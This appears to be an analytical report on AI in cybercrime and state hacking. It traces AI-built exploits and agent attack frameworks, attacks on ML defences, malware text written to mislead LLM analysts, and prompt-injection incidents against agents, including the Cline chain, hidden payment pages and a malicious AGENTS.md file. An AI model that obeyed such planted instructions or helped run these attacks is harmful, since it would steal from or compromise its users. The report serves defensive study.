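Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. They are highly confident that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw, but they don't think it was Gemini. It is unknown how much the criminals did themselves, though they planned the campaign and would also have needed victims' passwords.

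Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack. If the criminals never used the exploit against a real victim, nobody is yet known to have carried out an attack with an AI-developed zero-day. States were also interested in using AI to work on exploits. North Korea's APT45, for example, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

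### Agent frameworks

An agent framework connects one or more AI models to hacking tools, records the results and selects the next step. Developers make many of these frameworks for penetration testers, as they did Metasploit and Cobalt Strike.

Google's May 2026 report describes a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. With Hexstrike, a model mapped the targets' internet-facing systems and switched between scanning tools as results came in. With Strix, several agents looked for flaws and checked that they were real. People chose the targets and set up the tools. Google doesn't report that the group broke into either target.

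By September Google had also documented criminals using agents in this way. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud servers, then built a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for weak systems, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without further help. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, they collected thousands of login credentials, and the campaign took less than six hours from planning to theft.

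SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a criminal group better known for tampering with software that developers download. ITPro and SiliconANGLE mention only an attacker who seemed to want money.

Some state groups were still building their frameworks at that point. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one China-linked group that tried to use Gemini to design an automated attack system, and another that was experimenting with a system to exploit flaws and continue the attack after a break-in.

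Individuals can use these frameworks too. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders to an agent through Telegram. The agent, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek, found targets, obtained exploit tools and started attacks on its own. But the attacker carried out the confirmed break-ins manually. It is unclear whether this person was a criminal, a hobbyist or a contractor.

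More serious cases followed in the autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises defenders on highly automated intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks. Arghire (2026) reported on 17 November, in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, that both state groups and criminals were adopting multi-agent frameworks.

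SecurityBrief Asia reported that, as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to exploit zero-days against real targets. The November case is a clear advance in autonomy, but it may not have involved zero-days, since an AI framework can also write exploits for flaws that are already public.

Agent frameworks now meet two of the three conditions for being commonplace: unrelated groups in two attacker classes use them, and anyone can get them ready-made. It is less certain that they meet the third, which is appearing regularly in incident reports. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts only seven incidents from November 2025 to August 2026, and its definition also covers AI systems that escaped the limits set for them. Tenable calls an extortionist named JADEPUFFER the first documented attacker of this kind, although GTG-2002 had used an agent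 for extortion about a year earlier.

### Did states lead?

The order depends on how narrowly the technique is defined.

| Use of AI | First known user | Next attacker class | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that queries a model | Russian state group, June 2025 | Possibly criminals, by November 2025 (QUIETVAULT) | At most 5 months |
| AI agent working inside victims' networks | Criminal, July 2025 | Chinese state group, by mid-September 2025 | About 7 to 11 weeks |
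| Framework with several agents | Chinese state group, by mid-September 2025 | Criminals, by September 2026 | About 12 months or less |
| Zero-day developed with AI | Criminals, by May 2026 (perhaps never used) | None known | – |

Most of these dates are when a company noticed an attack. The Chinese group must have started work before mid-September 2025, because it had already built its system by then. If it first attacked someone before July, a state would also be first in the second row.

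Judged by MITRE's comparison of defences, most AI-run hacking is a faster way of using old techniques. Defenders can stop an agent that tries stolen passwords with the same measures that stop a person doing so. Speed could still make it a new technique if it forces defenders to change their methods, for example because an attack is over before anyone has read the first alert.

AI-run hacking is more like ClickFix than like phone exploits, because a criminal can subscribe to the same coding agent as a spy. States also have a reason to avoid commercial models, because the company running the model may see what they are doing. The Chinese group exposed its targets and methods to an American company, which then published an account of them. A criminal who only needs to collect a ransom has less to lose from being discovered.

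### What AI companies cannot see

AI companies can directly observe only the misuse of their own models. Anthropic says its case studies are specific to Claude, although it thinks they probably reflect how attackers use other leading models. Google also learns about attacks through Mandiant's investigations, so it can sometimes find evidence that an attacker used another company's model.

An attacker who runs a freely available model on private servers doesn't appear in any AI company's records. ITPro reports that UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, hosted its own model on hacked cloud servers during a campaign against US medical facilities. State agencies have the staff and equipment to do this more easily than most criminals, so the public record probably understates state use of AI more than criminal use.

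The public record also covers some countries more than others. The state groups in these cases come from China, Russia and North Korea, and most of the reports come from American companies. So the lack of reports about American and allied agencies, or about commercial surveillance vendors, isn't good evidence that they were slower to use AI.

### Why criminal forums give a different picture

Hughes and colleagues found much less change when they studied what criminals say to each other. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions that began on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They found no credible accounts of forum members using AI to discover new flaws, and almost no discussion of agents running botnets or similar criminal services.

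The main users were people who already made small profits from large amounts of automated content, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. AI also saved experienced programmers time. Beginners gained little, because they often couldn't correct the code it produced and ready-made attack scripts worked better. One group selling a chatbot for criminals admitted that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

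An update covering the period up to July 2026 found that forum members had begun using Claude widely in January, but mostly for ordinary programming. They used agents mainly for dull administrative work. Hughes and colleagues still saw no major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime.

Other studies of criminals also found slow uptake. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found a slight shift towards AI in the year after the company's first study in November 2023, but many forum users were still sceptical. Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, but the security company Group-IB reached a similar conclusion after months of watching closed forums and scammers' chats. It found people and AI working together but no fully autonomous crime.

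The sources disagree more about the market for criminal AI tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 report says the market matured that year and almost every notable tool was advertised as useful for phishing. Hughes and colleagues also saw many adverts but little evidence that the tools helped their buyers. They warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

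Successful criminals have an incentive to keep quiet, so the forum evidence could instead understate their success with AI. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked well for hacking, people would be selling tools and guides for it. This argument is weaker for agents than for earlier tools, because anyone can get a capable agent from an AI company. When forum users asked for certain kinds of bots, others generally told them to use the companies' own products.

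Both accounts can be accurate, because forum studies describe what most criminals do, while company reports describe unusual cases. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 criminals use agents, and each attacks 17 organisations a month, as GTG-2002 did. Only 0.1% of the criminals would have adopted the technique, but they would attack 170 organisations a month. A forum study could reasonably find that hardly anything had changed, while investigators would have plenty of new cases.

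The two kinds of evidence are also consistent about skill. GTG-2002's operator apparently already knew how to attack a network, and the forums suggest that experienced people gain most from AI. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be true if getting help with ordinary code counts as using AI.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The forum data end in July 2026, more than three months before Google's report on ARTEX. If ready-made agent frameworks now spread the way Cobalt Strike did, later forum studies should find criminals sharing manuals for them and selling modified copies.

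## Who attacks AI-based defences?

Spammers were evading spam filters that used machine learning more than 20 years before the first known attack with an AI agent. Criminals later did the same to malware scanners and face recognition. Language models that inspect suspicious files are the newest target. Groups linked to North Korea and Russia were trying to mislead these models within 20 months of the first known attempt.

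### Spam filters

Early spam filters followed rules that people wrote, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase. In 1998 researchers at Stanford and Microsoft proposed a filter that learned from examples instead. The idea became popular after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published the essay "A Plan for Spam".

Such a filter counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in the same user's wanted mail. For a new message, it multiplies the odds of spam by a ratio for each word:

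odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Each *r* is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in wanted mail. Suppose the odds start even and a message contains "mortgage" (*r* = 20) and "approved" (*r* = 5). The odds that it is spam are then 100 to 1. If the message also contains a colleague's surname (*r* = 1/200), the odds become 1 to 2, and the message reaches the inbox.

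However, the sender chooses the words. During 2003, roughly a year after Graham's essay, many spammers reworded their messages to look more like ordinary mail. They didn't need to understand the statistics, since someone who sends millions of messages can try many versions. Researchers began publishing formal analyses of the contest in 2004, after spammers had already adapted. But the filters kept learning from new spam, and a filter trained on one person's mail gave weight to names that a spammer couldn't guess.

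The United States had no federal law against spam until January 2004, so many of these spammers were advertisers rather than criminals. They still fit the criminal class best because they wanted money and used the same methods as fraudsters. State groups face the same filters when they send phishing emails.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In a 2014 demonstration, a model correctly labelled a picture of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

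Research on the subject took off in 2013, when several teams showed that neural networks and other models had this weakness. Many of the attack methods use the model's gradient, which measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Computing it normally requires a copy of the model. Researchers have published thousands of papers on how attackers could defeat machine learning, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which looked for signs that real attackers use such methods.

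Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined data from a security company that used deep learning to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the company's model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the model's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

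Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, count over 9,000 "evasions" in one month, apparently the same pages. "Evasion" may be too strong a word, because the model flagged these pages as doubtful. The researchers also showed 126 people pages that had got past one company's detector. The best-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people recognised the crude ones. A page that gets past the detector may therefore still not deceive the victim.

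Real defences also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the first blocked attackers who sent many test messages. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few messages reached.

Attackers have beaten even a standalone model without using gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of effort.

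Researchers rarely asked whether their attacks would be profitable. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

This evidence is limited to one incident database and one month of one company's data, and neither would include an attack that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

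In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the finding for systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search, so it adds little evidence about recent attackers. It does explain that gradients would be of little use against these systems because outsiders have no copy of the model and can't easily query it. They can make simple changes to their traffic without a copy or queries.

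### Malware scanners

Developers of malware have long tested it against scanners before using it. A service called Scan4You let criminals check files against dozens of antivirus products from about 2009 until police arrested its operators in 2017. Antivirus companies were adding trained models during those years, so some customers were attacking AI-based defences, perhaps without knowing it. States did similar work. CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 included notes on getting past particular antivirus products.

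Attackers can also change malware much more than the "slightly altered" pictures, as long as the program still runs, because people don't look at a malicious file the way they look at a picture.

Researchers continue to find weaknesses in commercial products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack one, but acknowledges that real attackers might rely on trial and error instead. It assumes that they would still follow much the same strategy. If so, the lack of gradients in real attacks is little evidence of how safe a scanner is.

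AI has since made trial and error easier. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against endpoint detection products, which watch computers for suspicious behaviour. Sophos linked the attacker to ransomware and data theft, and discovered the system when some of the test files set off alerts. Endpoint products combine models with fixed rules, so a file that gets past a product hasn't necessarily evaded a model.

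### Identity checks

Banks and government services often ask customers to prove who they are by showing their face to a phone camera. Software checks whether the face matches a photo on record and whether a live person is present. Criminals usually attack the second check, using a fake that shows the right face, so the match itself can be correct. These fakes are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

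The best-known early case is a Chinese tax fraud. ID Tech Wire reports that two people surnamed Wu and Zhou began it in 2018 and set up a shell company that issued false tax invoices. Prosecutors in Shanghai said the group had fooled a government identity check with altered personal information and high-definition photographs bought on the black market, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The invoices totalled up to 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. The fraudsters themselves made much less, in the millions of yuan, according to The Star (2021).

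This kind of fraud later became cheap. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes three people in China who bought photos from another group for 50 to 100 yuan each. They turned the photos into moving faces with AI software and used them to unlock accounts and pass apps' identity checks. By August 2026, a university student in Changsha who had bought the software online had been sentenced to prison, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). The student used fake face videos to get past payment platforms' checks and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups that stole more than 50,000 yuan from victims' bank accounts.

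Similar attacks have occurred elsewhere. Hong Kong police said in 2023 that a gang had used deepfakes at least 20 times to pass face checks with other people's lost identity cards. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially in identity documents. These cases were unconfirmed, and reports may have risen because banks started looking harder.

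A fraud that gets past a face check doesn't prove that anyone used a deepfake, either. Caixin Global (2022) reports that Li, a Beijing resident, lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021, although the bank was supposed to verify the transfer by face recognition. A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded Li to move the money into a new account. Such a caller might also persuade a victim to look into the camera for the face check.

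### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Analysts increasingly give a language model the text inside a suspicious file and ask it what the program does. Whoever wrote the file can include sentences meant for the model, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at a defender.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), published on 25 June, was the first report of malware containing text meant to deceive an AI model. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded the program, which its author named Skynet, to VirusTotal earlier that month. Its text told the model to report that it had found no malware. This failed against both models that Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Skynet looked unfinished, and Check Point could only guess at the author's motives.

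An older example, FRUITSHELL, came to light later. It is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and it includes a comment meant to convince AI tools that it is harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for Cisco's security research group Talos, treats it as the first malware of this kind. Its file name suggests a date of January 2025. It comes from a public collection that SourcePulse's *PSSW100AVB* describes as scripts for penetration testing, so its author was probably a researcher or hobbyist. By November 2025, Google Cloud had listed FRUITSHELL as malware seen in real operations, but the first attacker to use it has not been identified.

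Others soon copied the comment. Over 15 months, Talos found it word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the attackers had copied only the technique.

By 2026 attackers with known backers or clearer aims were using similar text:

- In March Unit 42 reported its first case of a scam web page that tried to get past an AI system for reviewing adverts.
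- On 22 May someone uploaded a Mac backdoor to VirusTotal that contained 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it to North Korea with high confidence.
- In June the Hades campaign hid malicious code in packages that programmers download, including tools for biologists. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, describes text meant to make a model refuse to continue.
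- In August the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used the same idea against a target in Ukraine (Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) infers that the group expected the target to have AI among its defences.

The state groups followed quickly. The North Korean sample appeared 11 months after Check Point's report and about 16 months after FRUITSHELL. It is harder to say when criminals started, because nobody has identified most of the people who copied FRUITSHELL's comment. The scam page is the earliest case with an obvious criminal motive.

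In Talos's tests of such text, the best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. A defender could give each file to three models and treat it as malicious if any of them flags it. If the models' mistakes were independent, the text would then succeed only about 4% of the time (0.35³). The real figure would probably be higher because models tend to make similar mistakes.

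Even when the text works on a model, other parts of the defence may still catch the malware. SC Media reports that the security company Socket, which analysed Hades, said ordinary scanning methods still caught the code. Socket considered the trick practical mainly against systems that rely on a language model for the first check. A refusal helps the attacker only if the system then lets the file through, and a defender could treat the refusal as a warning. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable to the model, so scanners can search for it.

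No well-documented break-in has yet succeeded because of such text. But adding a comment takes almost no effort and the attacker can still use every other method, so by the adoption inequality even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile.

### How common each attack is

| Defence | First known hostile users | Other classes | Attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Spammers, by 2003 | States | Commonplace |
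| Malware scanners | Criminals, by about 2009 | States | Commonplace, mostly by trial and error |
| Identity checks | Criminals, from 2018 | None clearly documented | Growing |
| Language models that analyse files or adverts | Unidentified, in 2025 | Criminals and states, by mid-2026 | Growing |

Gradient-based attacks remain rare against all four, if attackers use them at all.

Attacks on identity checks are the closest to changing category. Criminals can buy the photos and the software, and banks regularly report suspected cases, so only a second attacker class is missing. Spies could also use false accounts, for example to pay for servers, and would have no reason to draw attention to those accounts by stealing a customer's savings.

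Text aimed at AI analysis has already reached two classes, and anyone can copy it, but it is still rare. Talos collected 84 samples in the four families it tracked between January 2025 and July 2026, or four to five a month, while the testing institute AV-TEST registers hundreds of thousands of new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Talos can't have found every sample, but even a thousand times as many would be a small fraction of all malware.

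## Who attacks AI agents?

Hobbyists were the first known attackers to use prompt injection on an unwilling target, in September 2022. Criminals have since caused most of the documented harm to people who use AI agents, but usually with ordinary malware hidden in software that agents depend on. There is no well-documented case of a state attacking someone else's AI agent.

### From pranks to hidden instructions

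In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with OpenAI's text model GPT-3, showed that it would ignore its instructions if the text it was processing contained an instruction to do so. On 12 September the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, which also mixes a stranger's text with a program's commands.

Three days later Twitter users tried it on a bot belonging to Remoteli.io, a remote jobs website. The bot used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. People tweeted new instructions at it and got it to post threats and claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The bot could only post tweets, so it was barely an agent, but its owner hadn't agreed to the experiment.

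Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. They hid instructions in a web page, and when Microsoft's Bing chatbot read the page, it tried to coax personal details out of its user. They warned that attackers could use the same method for fraud and data theft.

For more than two years, most real-world uses were much milder. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their résumés, website owners who told AI models to stay away, and academics who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers. These people fit none of the five attacker classes well. They wanted a small advantage from a model that was going to read their text anyway, and they only had to write one sentence to try it.

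### Attacks through the agent's software

The first well-known theft of money from an agent happened in March 2025, when someone got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency and had its own funds. The intruder queued two instructions there, with no need for hidden text, and the agent sent away about 55 ether, then worth about $106,000.

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers add to their editing software. In July 2025 an intruder got a malicious change into its public code, and Amazon released it to users. The change was meant to start the agent with permission to use all its tools and tell it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the code from running. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately faulty and that the aim was to expose Amazon's weak security. If that is true,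 the closest class for the intruder is "hobbyist".

A real theft followed in August, when an attacker published infected versions of Nx, a free tool that programmers use to assemble software. The infected versions stayed online for about five hours. The malware collected passwords and access keys, and looked for AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's machine. It started these agents with their permission checks switched off and asked them to list files that might hold keys or cryptocurrency wallets. Some agents refused. The malware then posted the stolen data publicly on the victims' own GitHub accounts, and the attacker or others later used stolen keys to expose thousands of private code collections.

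Nobody has publicly identified the Nx attacker, but the malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets, which suggests a criminal. It also closely matches Google's description of QUIETVAULT. If they are the same program, criminals took about two months, rather than up to five, to follow Russia's APT28 in using malware that queries a model.

In both the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the attacker's code was already on the victim's computer and sent the agent instructions as a user would, so neither attack needed prompt injection in the usual sense. The code could have deleted or copied the files itself. Using the agent saved the attacker from writing a search program, and may have looked less suspicious because the victim trusted the agent.

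OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on a person's own computer, with access to the computer's files and programs. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace. In February 2026 attackers were distributing malware disguised as skills. The security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, most from a single campaign that installed password-stealing malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that a malicious skill can use the agent's broad access to run code, download more malware and copy private data. The marketplace now scans every new skill and blocks or labels suspicious ones.

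A malicious skill is much like an infected browser extension, because a person has to choose to install it. It may contain text that misleads the agent, but normal code does the stealing.

Many agents rely on LiteLLM, a tool that connects an application to models from different AI companies and so often holds the access keys for all of them. In late March 2026 TeamPCP, the criminal group that Google later saw using agents to steal credentials, claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other popular projects. The group added a program called SANDCLOCK, which stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the machines where programmers build software. The group made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

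SANDCLOCK would have worked just as well inside software unrelated to AI. Google's analysts concluded that in early 2026 attackers had found no breakthrough way past the leading models' protections, and so relied on traditional software tampering. The work-averse model would predict this.

Criminals also steal access to AI models. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner, which took login details from more than 30,000 configuration files that programmers had accidentally left exposed online. Logins for AI services were the most common. Criminals resell them to people who want to use a model under someone else's name and at that person's expense.

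### When hidden text led to harm

An attack on Cline, a coding agent, may be the first in which indirect prompt injection contributed to a real compromise. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort the problem reports that strangers filed on GitHub. On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan published an attack in several steps:

1. The attacker files a report with instructions in its title.
2. The model reads the title and installs code that the attacker controls.
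3. That code tampers with stored files that Cline's release system later uses.
4. The release system gives up the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

Eight days later someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan says another person had found the test version of the attack and used it to get the publishing keys. The first known harm came almost exactly three years after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, but only days after a working method for attacking Cline became public.

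The attacker remains unidentified. The tampered version did little damage because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, which suggests a hobbyist or someone making a protest. A criminal with the same keys could have delivered a password stealer. The model was involved only in the first break-in, and the victims downloaded the tampered program in the ordinary way.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

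Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes a website posing as the manual for a software add-on. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it. They used off-screen text to tell the agent that the error meant a $3 licence was missing, and repeated this in a block of data that websites normally use to describe themselves to search engines. The page offered a card payment link and code for sending about 0.0012 ether to a fixed address. After a cryptocurrency payment, it displayed a fake licence key.

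This attack needs prompt injection to work on an agent, but it needs no malware. A $3 charge could easily fall below the amount at which an agent has to ask its owner for approval. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so its makers could earn money even if no agent paid.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it imaginary money with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four of the models (15%) paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. That share isn't the chance that a real agent would pay, because some models have far more users than others, and many real agents can't make payments or must ask first.

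A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when Zscaler also showed them the real DeBank site. When Zscaler left out the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. The likely victim would be a person who asks an assistant for DeBank's address and then logs in to the fake site.

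Zscaler found no loss from either campaign. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, so they probably came from something else. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses.

At least part of the payment campaign had been online for months. Zscaler used a GitHub account to link the campaign to ten websites. One of them, a page selling running shoes, was already on Unit 42's list on 3 March. Unit 42 had also found pages with instructions for agents to donate, buy a subscription or send $5,000 through PayPal. It reported no victims of these pages either.

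There are some signs that criminals are investing in the technique. Forcepoint's researchers found ten such prompts on live websites, and OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* notes that several sites used the same templates, which suggests a shared tool. In May, Check Point Research (2026) mentioned phishing campaigns that used indirect prompt injection. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use it against agents. A tool under development is weaker evidence than an attack, as the many adverts for criminal chatbots have shown.

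### Files that agents are meant to obey

When a coding agent starts work in a folder, it looks for an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md. Programmers use these files to explain how a project is organised and which tools to install. An agent that treats web pages as untrusted may still follow such a file, because it is designed to do so.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a malicious AGENTS.md file that the company found on a customer's computer in October 2026. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines until near the end, where it instructed the agent to install function-color, a known malware package, before starting the user's task. The agent tried to install it, but Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

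Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page can save a text file there under any name, without the user clicking anything. Operating systems warn people before they open a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file. In Forever's tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time. The tests show that this route works, but they don't establish that the attacker used it.

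Forever also says that about half of its customers have run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, so a company with 5,000 employees would count even if only one employee had done it. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that the figures are the company's own.

Attackers can also use instruction files to jailbreak their own agents. Check Point Research describes a criminal who broke into Mexican government agencies and had written hacking instructions in the file that the criminal's own agent read at the start of each session. Counts of "malicious configuration files" may include both jailbreaks like this one and prompt injections.

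### What researchers have shown

Some experiments have reached real companies. A file called llms.txt tells AI models where to find a website's documentation. On 120 domains, researchers found such files referring to names that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. An attacker could register one of these names and put malware there. The researchers planted code this way, and agents inside corporate networks installed it. The agents were following faulty documentation written in good faith, with no hidden commands, so a filter for suspicious instructions would probably have found nothing.

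Other attacks have so far been demonstrated only in the laboratory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four such demonstrations from about ten days in July 2026. In one, the company Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could fake a user's click with six lines of code. The fake click made Anthropic's browser agent start one of its nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, the task ran silently.

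### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | Attacker | What the agent did | Known harm | Was prompt injection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteli.io, September 2022 | Hobbyists | Posted absurd replies | Embarrassment | Yes, direct |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Criminal | Sent cryptocurrency | About $106,000 | No, the intruder controlled the agent |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Probably a hobbyist | Nothing, because the code failed | None reported | No |
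| Nx, August 2025 | Probably a criminal | Searched for keys and wallets | Stolen keys, exposed private code | No |
| OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Criminals | Loaded malicious skills | Stolen passwords | Mostly not |
| Cline, February 2026 | Unknown | Ran an outsider's code | About 4,000 unwanted downloads | Yes, indirect |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Criminals | Nothing unusual | Stolen cloud keys, some used for extortion | No |
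| Payment pages, by March 2026 | Criminals | Paid, but only in tests | None documented | Yes, indirect |
| AGENTS.md, October 2026 | Unknown, probably a criminal | Tried to install malware | None, because it was blocked | Yes, to deliver ordinary malware |

The Nx and LiteLLM attacks probably did the most damage, and neither attacker had to mislead a model. But the comparison is biased towards attacks like these because they leave more evidence. Investigators can study a copy of the tampered package, and its publisher usually announces the problem. If an attacker uses a web page to trick an agent into spending $3, the only trace may be one line on a card statement.

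### Have states attacked agents?

None of these incidents has a known link to a state or a commercial surveillance vendor. Google's May 2026 report describes Chinese, North Korean and Russian groups using AI for many purposes, but names no state group that attacked an AI system.

States know how to use prompt injection. By August 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Russia had put text in their malware to mislead AI tools that analyze it. States would also have good reason to attack agents, because an assistant that can read a minister's email is a valuable source of intelligence. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions that could later make the assistant leak internal information, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected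 no customers.

A spy using such a flaw would leave few signs, because the assistant routinely reads mail and fetches web addresses. As with Spectre, the lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against large-scale use than against a few secret operations. The Cline and AGENTS.md attackers are also unidentified, though installing OpenClaw on 4,000 random machines would be unusual for a spy.

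States may have had little need for the technique. They can still get into most organisations through stolen passwords and unpatched network devices, and until recently few officials gave an AI agent access to anything secret.

### How many hidden prompts are on the web?

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

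Most of the genuine cases Google found were pranks, attempts to keep AI models away, helpful notes for AI summaries, and businesses promoting themselves. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) has since warned that hidden promotional instructions could also steer the agents that companies use.

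The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, and the rise could easily be chance if the numbers were small, such as an increase from 25 pages to 33. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. The archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including email, where an attacker would reach a particular person's agent.

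Unit 42's data show a similar mixture. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. For example, one page told models to print "cabbage" five million times. Destroying data came second at 14.2%, and getting past AI moderation third at 9.5%. About 85% of the prompts relied on plain persuasion, such as claiming to be the system's administrator. Unit 42 gives no totals either, and these figures describe what the prompts' writers wanted rather than what any agent did.

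### Check Point's fivefold rise

Check Point Research reported that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. Check Point's marketing page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, describes this more broadly as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections in three months.

The researchers treat length as a clue because instructions hidden in documents or aimed at agents tend to be longer. But length can't reliably separate these from attacks that users type or paste in themselves, since many of the jailbreaks that ChatGPT users shared in 2023 were long too.

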